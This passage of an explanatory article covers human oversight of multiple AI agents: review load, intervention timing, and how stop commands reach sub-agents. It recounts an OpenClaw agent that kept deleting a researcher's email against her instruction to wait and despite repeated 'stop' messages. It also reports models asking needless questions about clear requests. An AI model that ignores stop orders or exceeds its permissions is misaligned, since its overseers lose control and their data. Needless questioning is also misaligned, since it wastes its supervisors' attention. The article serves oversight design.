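The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. With ParallelPilot, participants worked 63% faster and were much more aware of when an agent needed them, but they did not feel clearly better at correcting it. Nine participants found the agents' output equally easy to verify in both conditions, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without.

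The gain in speed would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because nobody in the study had to review code or merge changes. Participants also worked for only twenty minutes, which left little time to forget what an agent was doing. They got the planner, the logs and the dashboard together, so the study can't separate the effect of better supervision from that of a better plan. These developers could keep 3.25 agents busy, but they may have been able to vouch for the work of fewer.

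### Work that is slow to check

Agents write much faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second for coding agents, compared with about 5 for an adult reader. It would therefore take six to nine people reading full-time to keep up with one agent that wrote without a break.

The fan-out formula doesn't show this problem, because NT/IT + 1 can never fall below 1. If an agent writes for 12 minutes and the manager needs 80 minutes to read the result, her fan-out is 1.15, but only if the agent waits while she reads. More often it starts on the next task, and unread work piles up.

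*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

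When the company reached its target after ten months, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

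The company was able to raise fan-out beyond what its reviewers could examine closely, but the reviews became less thorough. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but reviewers who approve code without reading it have very little real control over it, despite their formal authority.

The shares of pull requests that developers merged and later undid stayed roughly stable, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These measures miss many defects and provide little information about how hard the code will be to maintain, so He and colleagues do not rule out problems of either kind. The study also covers only one company, which is unusually committed to AI and sets no limits on spending for the tools.

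Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects, where people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For contributors it calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, so agents cannot explain the whole gap between 80% and 30%.

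### When many machines call at once

The formulas use averages, but machines that share a weakness tend to need help at the same time. If the clinic's text-message provider breaks down, every agent that sends messages will ask the manager what to do.

Waymo's driverless taxis showed the effect on a large scale. A car that is unsure what to do can request information or advice from a remote assistance worker, but the car still does the driving. Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one worker for about 43 cars. By the basic formula, if a call took one minute, each car would have to go 42 minutes between calls.

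On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. According to the company's blog post a few days later, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

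Waymo did not publish the length of the queue, but an example with invented call rates shows how fast one can grow. Suppose 1,000 cars each call once every ten minutes, or 6,000 calls an hour. Seventy people who need a minute per call can answer 4,200 an hour, even if the rest of the fleet makes no calls. After an hour, 1,800 calls are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait about 26 minutes.

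Sharing the work among several people helps on ordinary days. NASA's *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* examines remote flying in which a team of *m* pilots jointly manages *N* aircraft, and a pilot who is free can help when another is busy. But if a single event makes most of the machines request help at once, all the supervisors are busy. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively and request help less often. This lengthens neglect time, the time a machine can run without human attention, in conditions where a wrong decision by the software would be repeated across the fleet.

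### What summaries, rankings and automated reviewers hide

A summary shortens interaction time because the person has less to read. But some participants in the ParallelPilot study noticed that they had lost a benefit of switching between windows, which had been tedious but had refreshed their memory of each agent's work. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another tended to keep moving forward and ask fewer follow-up questions.

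Summaries can also report an agent's decisions instead of its progress. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat panel next to the main conversation. It follows an agent's run and lists choices the user never specified. In a test with 16 people, it helped participants notice gaps in their own instructions. A manager who read "included the type of visit in each message" would immediately remember the shared phones. But participants also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. They were following only one agent, and a manager with five would have five such lists to read.

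Ranking helps a person choose which items to read, but each item still takes as long to read. ParallelPilot draws attention to an agent that has finished, hit an error, asked a question or got stuck. An agent that works steadily on the wrong thing gives none of these signals until it reports success. Ranking by risk can also miss problems. Suppose the agents make 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, and the ranking puts 16 of the harmful ones in the top 100. A manager who checks only those 100 avoids nine-tenths of the work but misses four harmful changes. To find out how good the ranking is, she also has to check some of the other 900, and a random sample of 100 of them would miss all four about six times in ten. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer look at.

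Automated reviewers take whole items off a supervisor's list, but this does not always leave her with less to do. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) estimates that the workload of people who maintain projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, rose by about 14% after the projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, probably in part because people and bots both submitted more changes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers credited AI review with better quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because the most overloaded teams were the quickest to adopt it.

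A person can't tell from an automated reviewer's approval whether the reviewer understood the purpose of a change or only its code. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, it may overlook the same mistakes.

Stricter automated checks can also keep agents from making progress. Adomaitis describes an experiment in which a group of agents worked on a large software product for two weeks with very little human involvement. When every intermediate result had to pass its check perfectly before the next step, the agents kept going in loops. They made progress only once they could continue with good-enough code and repair it later. The clinic manager could accept this approach for the booking page's layout, but not for text messages to patients, which cannot be corrected once sent.

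## When to intervene and when to wait

When the clinic manager steps in, she spends attention that her other agents may need, and she disturbs work that might have gone well without her. She should therefore intervene only if the expected gain over letting the agents continue exceeds the cost of her attention and the disruption. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this gain the intervention advantage:

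advantage = E[*U* | intervene, *h*] − E[*U* | continue, *h*]

Here *h* is the history of the run so far, *U* is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

Suppose two of the manager's agents each have a 50% risk of failing. The first lacks the password for the hosting account, which the manager knows, and her help would raise its chance of success by 40 percentage points. The second is trying to connect to an unreliable text-message service, and her best suggestion, a different setting, would add only 5 points. If the burden of each intervention on her is equivalent to 10 points, helping the first agent brings a net gain of 30 points and helping the second a net loss of 5. A dashboard that displayed only the risk of failure would show the same warning for both.

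### Mixed initiative

Software assistants raised the same problem in the 1990s because they kept offering help at the wrong moment. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied decision theory to that problem. In a mixed-initiative system, the user and the software work on the same task, and either can start an action.

His example was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's email program Outlook. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment itself. Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if not. The expected value of acting is

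*p* × (value of acting if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if unwanted)

and the other two options have formulas of the same form. LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value.

With some invented values, the rule becomes two thresholds. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wants it and 1 if not. Asking is worth 0.8 in both cases, because it leads to the right result but takes some of the user's time. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected value of acting is *p*, of doing nothing 1 − *p*, and of asking 0.8. LookOut should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. If the user is concentrating on something else and a question is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only when *p* is between 0.4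 and 0.6.

Horvitz also studied the best moment for an offer. Users took longer to want the calendar when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user ignored a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared. When it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week instead of guessing the day.

The manager compares expected values when deciding whether to interrupt agents, as LookOut did when deciding whether to interrupt a person. But LookOut could use thresholds on a single probability because the value of its help depended mainly on whether the user wanted an appointment. The probability of failure is not enough for the manager to decide, because it does not include what she can do about the particular problem, which determines the value of her help.

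### Why a risk score is a poor trigger

Many monitoring systems intervene when an agent's predicted risk of failure crosses a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that this is the best policy in some one-step problems. But an agent's run has many steps, and intervening can be worth much more at one step than at another.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) formalize the objection in *Calibration Is Not Control*. At any point in a run, a controller can let the agent continue, hand the task to someone else, or quit, and it should take the action with the highest expected value. A risk score describes only what happens if the agent continues. Zhang and colleagues call a summary of the run "sufficient for control" if a controller using only that summary can always choose a best action. A risk score fails this test whenever two situations have the same score but need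 different actions.

The loss is the value a fully informed controller achieves minus the best value achievable from the summary alone. Suppose the manager's two kinds of problem are equally common. If she can tell them apart, she intervenes only in the kind where she gains 30 points, for an average gain of 15. If she knows only that the risk is 50%, she has to treat them alike, and intervening in both gains an average of (30 − 5)/2 = 12.5. Without the missing information, she loses 2.5 points per agent.

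Better calibration does not recover this loss. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the runs with a score of 70% fail. Recalibration can correct scores that are generally too high or too low, but the usual methods keep the runs in the same order and do not separate runs with equal scores.

To measure the loss, Zhang and colleagues needed to know what would have happened under each action, so they used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks that can be replayed exactly. They replayed each run by agents built on two small open models up to a chosen point, then tried every option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. Regret is how far the outcome of a controller's choice fell short of the best of these outcomes.

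A controller trained to predict failure had an average regret of 0.513. Training it to predict the value of the handover instead, with the same input, learning method and form of decision rule, cut regret to 0.094. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, so a high score was little help in choosing between them. Recalibrating another score, based on the agent's confidence, cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change its regret.

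In a second test, on 300 new tasks, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, took over when the controller handed a task on.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over according to the risk of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Use a controller trained on the outcomes of handovers | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |

The better controller intervened less often and succeeded more often. However, the scoring penalized a failure as much as it rewarded a success, and even this controller scored only slightly better than quitting every task at the start. The gains were also much smaller on other benchmarks. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was just a second look by the same model, regret fell by 0.029 on one and by an amount indistinguishable from zero on the other.

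No people took part, and the penalty for a handover was a fixed number, so these experiments do not measure a human supervisor's attention. The method also requires replaying the same situation, and the clinic cannot send the same reminder to the same patients three times to find out when the manager should have stepped in.

An intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested interventions by a language model that criticised agents during their work. Let *s* be the share of runs that succeed without help, *r* the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it disrupts. Intervening in every run then changes the success rate by

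(1 − *s*)*r* − *s* × *d*

If *r* and *d* are both 10%, intervening raises the success rate by 6 points when only 20% of runs would succeed anyway and lowers it by 6 points when 80% would. In the experiments, interventions likewise consistently harmed agents that usually succeeded, in some cases severely, and helped agents with low success rates by about 1 to 3 points. The paper recommends estimating *r* and *d* in a small trial before switching such a system on. The manager could do something similar by noting for a week which of her corrections helped.

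### Errors that agents correct themselves

One reason to wait is that the agent may notice and correct its own mistake. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%, without outside help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed a step later, and returned to the airline's page.

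Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in the set covering desktop and browser work, but from only 32.8% in the purely web-based set. The two sets used different agents and models, so the type of work may not explain the gap. The model did affect recovery. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. A manager who learned when to step in with one model may therefore intervene too often with its successor.

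Agents that had recovered from one error resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. Another possible explanation is that some types of error are easy to fix, the second time as well as the first.

Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps in the desktop set and three on the web, although the slowest took 78. In the desktop set, agents eventually recover on their own from about 55 of 100 errors, with roughly half of those recoveries coming within two steps. About 73 errors remain after two steps, and agents will still recover from about 28 of them. A short wait is therefore informative, because if the agent has not recovered after two steps, the chance that it will do so alone has fallen from 55% to about 38%, which strengthens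 the case for intervening.

It is harder to tell immediately which errors will last. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that used the task, the last few steps and any screenshots. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agent left unresolved, depending on the agent's underlying model. About 30% of its warnings concerned errors that the agent later fixed. Its input also included the fact that an error had just occurred, which a supervisor would first have to discover.

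The study concluded, without testing any interventions, that managers should first help with errors that agents are unlikely to fix themselves. This is reasonable, but a manager may not be able to fix those errors either, which is the weakness Zhang and colleagues found in risk scores. Recovering from one error also did not guarantee that an agent would finish its task. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they resolved every error, but only 18% when they resolved some, about the same as when they resolved none.

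Human judgement is not a firm standard for timing. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators used the same written criteria to mark where they would intervene in recorded agent runs. They agreed on timing only slightly more than chance would predict, and did not agree at all on what kind of intervention to make. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people who helped a student with brain teasers intervened less often and much later than language models did. Neither result shows whose timing was better, which would require comparing outcomes, as the replay experiments did.

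### Neglect benevolence in robot swarms

Waiting can help even when no agent has made a mistake, because a group may need time to carry out one command before it can respond well to the next. Researchers who study robot swarms call this neglect benevolence. The fan-out formula instead assumes that a robot's performance only declines when it is left alone.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people each steered a swarm of 40 simulated robots in search of hidden targets. Each robot received the operator's new direction with a slight error, then repeatedly adjusted its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. If one robot turned 30 degrees too far left and its neighbour 30 degrees too far right, one round of averaging would correct both. A new command sent before that round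 would introduce new errors, and the swarm could drift apart. A scattered swarm found fewer targets, because a target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time.

Each participant worked under three conditions: no delay, a 10-second delay in each direction, and the same delay plus a display of where the robots would soon be.

| Average | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
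|---|---|---|---|
| Commands issued | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Because the delay made people wait to see the effect of each command, they issued fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence. The support is indirect, since operators with a delay also had worse information about where the swarm was and found fewer targets. With the predictive display, the number of targets found no longer differed significantly from the condition without delay, although 21 participants are too few to show that the two were equal.

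The theoretical case is stronger. *Neglect Benevolence in human control of robotic swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that the effect exists in a class of linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the input, and gives an algorithm for calculating the best moment for a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can learn to come close to that moment, especially if a display shows how close the robots are to agreement. *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues) cites earlier work in which people almost always gave commands too soon.

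Nobody has proved a similar result for agents built on language models, but the clinic's project could behave in a comparable way. Suppose the database agent is changing how the program stores appointments, and the booking page's agent has not yet adapted to the change. The manager opens the page, finds it broken and orders a repair, although the page would have worked ten minutes later without one. The agent repairs the page for the old database and has to redo the work when the change is complete.

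### Electric Elves and the decision to hand over

An agent can also ask the manager to step in. In research on adjustable autonomy, agents vary how much they decide themselves and transfer particular decisions to people. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studies this in Electric Elves, a system that a research group at the University of Southern California used in its own office for more than six months.

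Each member of the group had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for a presentation. Its hardest and most frequent decision was whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. A handheld computer with GPS provided some location data, but Friday often lacked information about where its user was or what the user intended. The user could supply that information, but could not answer questions all day.

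The first version chose once for each decision whether to ask the user and wait or to decide alone. In the researchers' words, it "failed dramatically". If Friday asks and the user is out of reach, everyone else in the meeting waits too. If Friday decides alone to avoid the delay, it may make a bad decision that affects the whole group.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a strategy, a planned sequence of steps. Friday might ask the user, wait, tell the other agents that the meeting will start late, and then decide for itself if the user still hasn't answered. Announcing a delay inconveniences people, but it allows time for a better decision.

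An invented example shows the advantage. Suppose a right decision is worth 100 points and a wrong one nothing. The user always decides correctly but has only a 60% chance of answering in time, while Friday alone is right 70% of the time. Asking and waiting is worth 60 points on average, and deciding alone is worth 70. Asking first and deciding alone if no answer comes is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88. Even if the delay loses the group 8 points, the combined strategy is still worth 80.

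Friday planned these sequences with a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when each one changes the options that follow. Planning ahead matters because several short postponements can annoy colleagues more than one long one. Over several months, the agents made many thousands of such decisions, which the researchers judged to be consistently sensible. The researchers were evaluating their own system in their own office, but the decisions involved real meetings and users who often failed to reply.

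A strategy of asking first can also produce too many questions. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave small language models instructions such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam". Even when there was only one such draft, four of the five model families in the main study asked an unnecessary question 84% to 90% of the time. In those four, the researchers could tell from the model's internal activity that it had correctly registered the request as clear. A prompt instruction meant to reduce the problem made it worse, but directly changing the internal activity removed most of the simulated burden on the supervisor.

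Zavattari and colleagues selected models that had this fault and used a rule-based program in place of a human supervisor, so their figures do not measure how common the problem is. In the clinic's project, no agent asked about shared phones, but the figures do show that agents can also make the opposite mistake and ask unnecessary questions. A question is worth the manager's time only if her answer could change what the agent does.

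### When waiting is dangerous

Two equally likely errors can call for different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* contrasts opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person.

The cost of waiting can be worked out in a simple model. Suppose the manager suspects an error and an intervention costs her *c* minutes. The agent will correct the error itself with probability *r*. If it does not, she intervenes later and also has to repair extra damage, which costs *H* minutes. Waiting therefore costs (1 − *r*)(*c* + *H*) on average, and it is better than intervening at once if

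*H* < *c* × *r*/(1 − *r*)

With *c* = 10 minutes and *r* = 0.55, as in the desktop tasks, she should wait if the extra damage would take less than about 12 minutes to repair, as with an untidy page layout.

Irreversible harm occurs whether or not the agent later notices its mistake. The expected loss from waiting is then *H* + (1 − *r*)*c*, so waiting is better only if *H* is less than *r* × *c*, or 5.5 minutes. If agents corrected 95% of their errors, the limit for reversible harm would rise to 190 minutes, but the limit for irreversible harm would rise only to 9.5. A text that tells a patient's family about an HIV test does far more harm than that, so an agent's good record of self-correction does not justify letting the message go out.

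The model also assumes that the damage does not spread. In an agent society, other agents may build on a wrong result before anyone corrects it. For example, if every wrong file leads to one more at each step, a single error becomes 4 wrong files after two steps and 1,024 after ten. The agent that made the first mistake may correct its own file and leave the copies untouched. The swarm research therefore applies only partly to agent societies. Waiting helped the robots because averaging with their neighbours made individual errors smaller. When agents copy each other's guesses, errors become more numerous, and the agents may agree on a wrong answer while the supervisor waits.

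For irreversible actions, the manager does better to set rules before the run starts than to rely on intervening in time. Users of Electric Elves sometimes wanted to be sure that a certain decision would come to them, so Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let a user forbid or require an action, whatever the agent's calculation recommended. The clinic manager could likewise let her agents write and test reminders freely but require her approval before any message leaves the clinic. She can do this only for actions she knows are irreversible. If a routine test of the booking program also sends real confirmations to patients, she may not find out until a patient calls.

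## How a stop, a correction or a takeover is carried out

Suppose a patient calls the clinic about a confirmation that was sent during a test. The manager types "Stop, this is going to patients!" in the chat with the orchestrator. Depending on the software, this message may stop the agents at once, be passed to the orchestrator's model as ordinary text, or wait in a queue until the test has finished.

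### From a comment to an undo

The kinds of intervention differ in force, and each needs something different from the system.

| Intervention | Example at the clinic | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | "The greeting sounds stiff" | A channel that reaches the right agent during the run |
| Changed instruction | "Leave out the doctor's name" | A way to replace the old instruction everywhere, including in the sub-agents' tasks and saved files |
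| Veto of one action | "Don't send this message" | A gate that holds the action until the manager answers |
| Pause | "Hold everything until I've spoken to the doctor" | Saved state, so that work can resume where it left off |
| Stop | "End this job" | A command path that bypasses the model, and a record of everything the job has started |
| Takeover | The manager writes to the patients herself | Access, passwords, knowledge of the situation, and a lock that keeps the agents from acting at the same time |
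| Undo | The manager restores deleted appointments | A log of changes, and an earlier state or a reverse action for each |

Comments and changed instructions work only if a model reads and acts on them. From the veto onwards, ordinary software can enforce the manager's decision, provided somebody built the gate or switch beforehand and the agents cannot bypass it.

A pause is harder to build than a stop because the world changes while the agents wait. An agent that resumes after an hour may book a patient into a slot that the receptionist has since given to someone else, so it has to recheck its information before continuing.

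An undo cannot reverse the effect of a text message that a patient has already read. Restoring a deleted appointment from a backup can also erase work the receptionist has done since the backup was made. To reverse only the agents' changes, the system needs a record of who changed what and in which order.

### Where the person is inserted

Early versions of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents that converse with each other, offered a simple choice. A component for human input sat in front of the part of each agent that wrote automatic replies, and could intercept incoming messages. A setting with three values determined when it asked a person:

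- NEVER: the agents run without human input.
- TERMINATE, the default: the software asks a person only when a condition for ending the conversation is met, for example when an agent has used up its allowed number of automatic replies. If the person answers, the count starts again.
- ALWAYS: the software asks at every message, and the person can reply, let the agent reply, or end the conversation.

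All three settings take effect between messages, so none of them interrupts a script that an agent has already started, such as one that sends 500 texts. Under the default, the manager can step in only when the agents are about to finish, which lets her extend the work but gives her little chance to slow or stop it. Each setting also applies to only one agent, so a person inserted at the orchestrator does not intercept messages between two sub-agents.

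Some newer frameworks can pause an agent just before it acts so that a person can review the action. LangChain's software can hold a proposed tool call until a person approves, edits or rejects it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action, or return control so that the person can change the details first. Such a check protects the clinic's patients only if every message passes through it. A script that contacts the text-message provider directly would bypass it.

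A person may also want to send a message when no agent has asked for one. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* describes four settings for messages that arrive during a run. By default, the software passes the message to the model the next time it calls the model. Two other settings hold messages until the run ends, then handle them one by one or, where possible, together. Under the fourth, any new message aborts the run and starts another. The same message can therefore be a comment, a request for later or a stop, and the person may not know which setting is on.

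### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting the email of Summer Yue, a safety and alignment researcher at Meta, after she told it to stop. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, and to do nothing until she told it to. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI tools closely, reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped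 only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

Two safeguards had failed by then, and the evidence about them differs in quality. One was Yue's rule that the agent should wait for approval. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software summarises older parts of a conversation to make room for new text, and the summary left out her instruction. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. However, when Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. Her question repeated the rule, so the answer is weak evidence of what was in the agent's context while it was deleting.

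Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that instructions in OpenClaw's memory file survive compaction. After the incident, the agent wrote the director's rule in that file, which makes the rule harder to lose. But the rule is still only text, so it protects the inbox less than denying the agent permission to delete would.

The other safeguard was OpenClaw's stop command, which bypassed the model. According to OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the software had until then aborted a run only if the message was "/stop" or consisted entirely of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched. The accounts do not give her version of OpenClaw, but if it worked this way, the software treated her commands as ordinary conversation, and "stop" on its own would have ended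 the run. Commenters told her the same at the time, according to Tom's Hardware.

The repair makes the inference more plausible because it added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" as stop phrases, and these are exactly what she had typed. It still treated "do not do that" as ordinary text, but the release notes in OpenClaw (2026) list that phrase as an addition too. The change log dates this release to 25 February, two days after Willison's post.

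The whole message must still match a phrase on the list. This makes sense because "stop texting patients who have moved" changes the instruction and should not end the job. But the clinic manager's message, "Stop, this is going to patients!", would not match even the longer list. "Wait", which OpenClaw has since removed, would not match either. A frightened person is unlikely to remember which words work, so a labelled button is safer. OpenClaw's web interface has one, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone.

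### The path of a stop command

Once the software recognises a stop command, the command still has to reach everything the job has started. In OpenClaw, "/stop" aborts the current run, clears the follow-up messages waiting in that session, and stops any sub-agents the run has started. The reply gives the number of sub-agents stopped. The developers added the queue clearing later, in *fix: hard-abort clears queues on /stop*. Without it, a message already waiting could set the agent to work again.

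Sub-agents can start further sub-agents. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives default limits of five levels of delegation and five active children per agent. At those limits, one orchestrator would have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 agents below it, although other limits keep real groups smaller. To stop them all, the software needs a record of which agent started which, including agents still waiting to start. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, runs above a session's limit, eight by default, wait for a free slot. If a stop cancels only the active runs, the queued ones can start in the freed slots.

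The order in which agents are stopped also matters. According to *sub agents*, a guide to Cloudflare's agent software, an aborted sub-agent stops immediately but restarts with its stored data intact the next time another agent calls it. If the clinic manager stops the agent that sends the texts but leaves the orchestrator running, the orchestrator may find the task unfinished and call the sender again. To prevent this, she has to stop the orchestrator first, or the software has to block new calls until she lifts the stop.

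Messages between agents can also restart a stopped job. A sub-agent may finish its work just before the stop, while its report is still on the way. If incoming reports normally wake the orchestrator, this one will restart a job that the manager thinks she has ended. One solution is to give each job an identifier and mark it as cancelled when the job is stopped, so that the software stores late messages from that job without acting on them.

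Other work runs outside the agents, such as background processes that an OpenClaw agent has started on the computer. According to the documentation, the user stops these by asking the agent to run a separate kill command. The user then depends on the model again to carry out the order, a dependence that a stop command is supposed to remove.

Closing a program does not always cancel its scheduled tasks. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, can run tasks at set times, but only while its desktop app is open and the computer is awake. Willison notes that if a task comes due while the app is closed, Cowork skips it and runs it automatically when the app opens again. A manager who closes her laptop has therefore only postponed the task. If the agents have already scheduled reminders through an outside text-message provider, stopping the agents will not stop the reminders, and she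 has to cancel them with the provider.

Stopping an agent immediately, partway through an action, may be worse than stopping it a little later. If an agent is moving 900 patient records to a new database and is stopped after 300, the booking page will find only some of the patients, because it looks for all of them in one database. Databases avoid this with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Stopping the agent then cancels the whole move and leaves the old records as they were. A batch of text messages can't be cancelled this way, because the messages already sent are on patients' phones. At best, the software can stop after the current message and list who has received one, so that nobody gets a second text when the job resumes.

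The manager needs that list as much as the stop itself. She cannot tell from a count of stopped sub-agents whether texts are still going out. She can find out in advance what keeps running by stopping the system during a harmless test.

### Intervenability

Yue had to choose between letting the agent continue and shutting down everything on the machine. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should offer an option between these two. He uses "intervention" only for a temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation resumes. This excludes emergency stops and permanent changes to the system, which he calls reconfiguration.

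Herrmann gives the example of the brake assistant in trucks. When a car joins the motorway close in front of the truck, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off. Sometimes they forget to switch it on again, which raises the risk of a serious collision. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a fixed time, with a signal when it comes back on. A burdensome restart creates a similar problem, because people who dread it tend to let a faulty process run or improvise workarounds.

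An intervention therefore needs a clear beginning and end. If the manager pauses the reminders for an afternoon, she should be able to see when they will resume without having to remember it. Everyone affected must also be able to tell at any moment who controls what. A receptionist who doesn't know about the pause will assume that patients have had their reminders. In Herrmann's example of a smart home, a security company must be able to verify that it was the resident who overrode an alarm.

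The person must also be able to end an intervention quickly and undo its effects, because the correction may be a mistake. Herrmann adds that the system should log each intervention, preferably with the person's reason. If the manager makes the same correction every day, somebody should reconfigure the system. She should also be able to direct an intervention at the part that has gone wrong. If reminders go out on a public holiday, for example, she might correct the calendar the agents read, change the rule for choosing dates, or block the reminders.

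Automatic resumption suits a brake assistant because leaving it off endangers people. With agents, the danger may be in resuming. If the manager has paused them because they were texting real patients, they should not restart just because an hour has passed. Herrmann also allows for systems that end an intervention themselves if the intervention might lead to danger. An agent society with that power would need a separate stop that only a person can lift.

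He derives these requirements from examples and older design guidelines, and acknowledges that they did not come from empirical studies. No complete intervention interfaces existed yet to test, and rare, unforeseen problems are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

### Drivers who take back the wheel

A partly automated car may ask its driver to take over at short notice, and manufacturers need to know how quickly people can do it. Researchers have tested this kind of intervention very often. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, covers 129 studies. Average takeover times in the experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

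Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something else that required them to look away from the road. They also took longer if the car gave no warning or only a visual one, if they had not yet experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and if the situation was less urgent. Because urgency affects the time, the mean partly depends on how many emergencies the researchers staged. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

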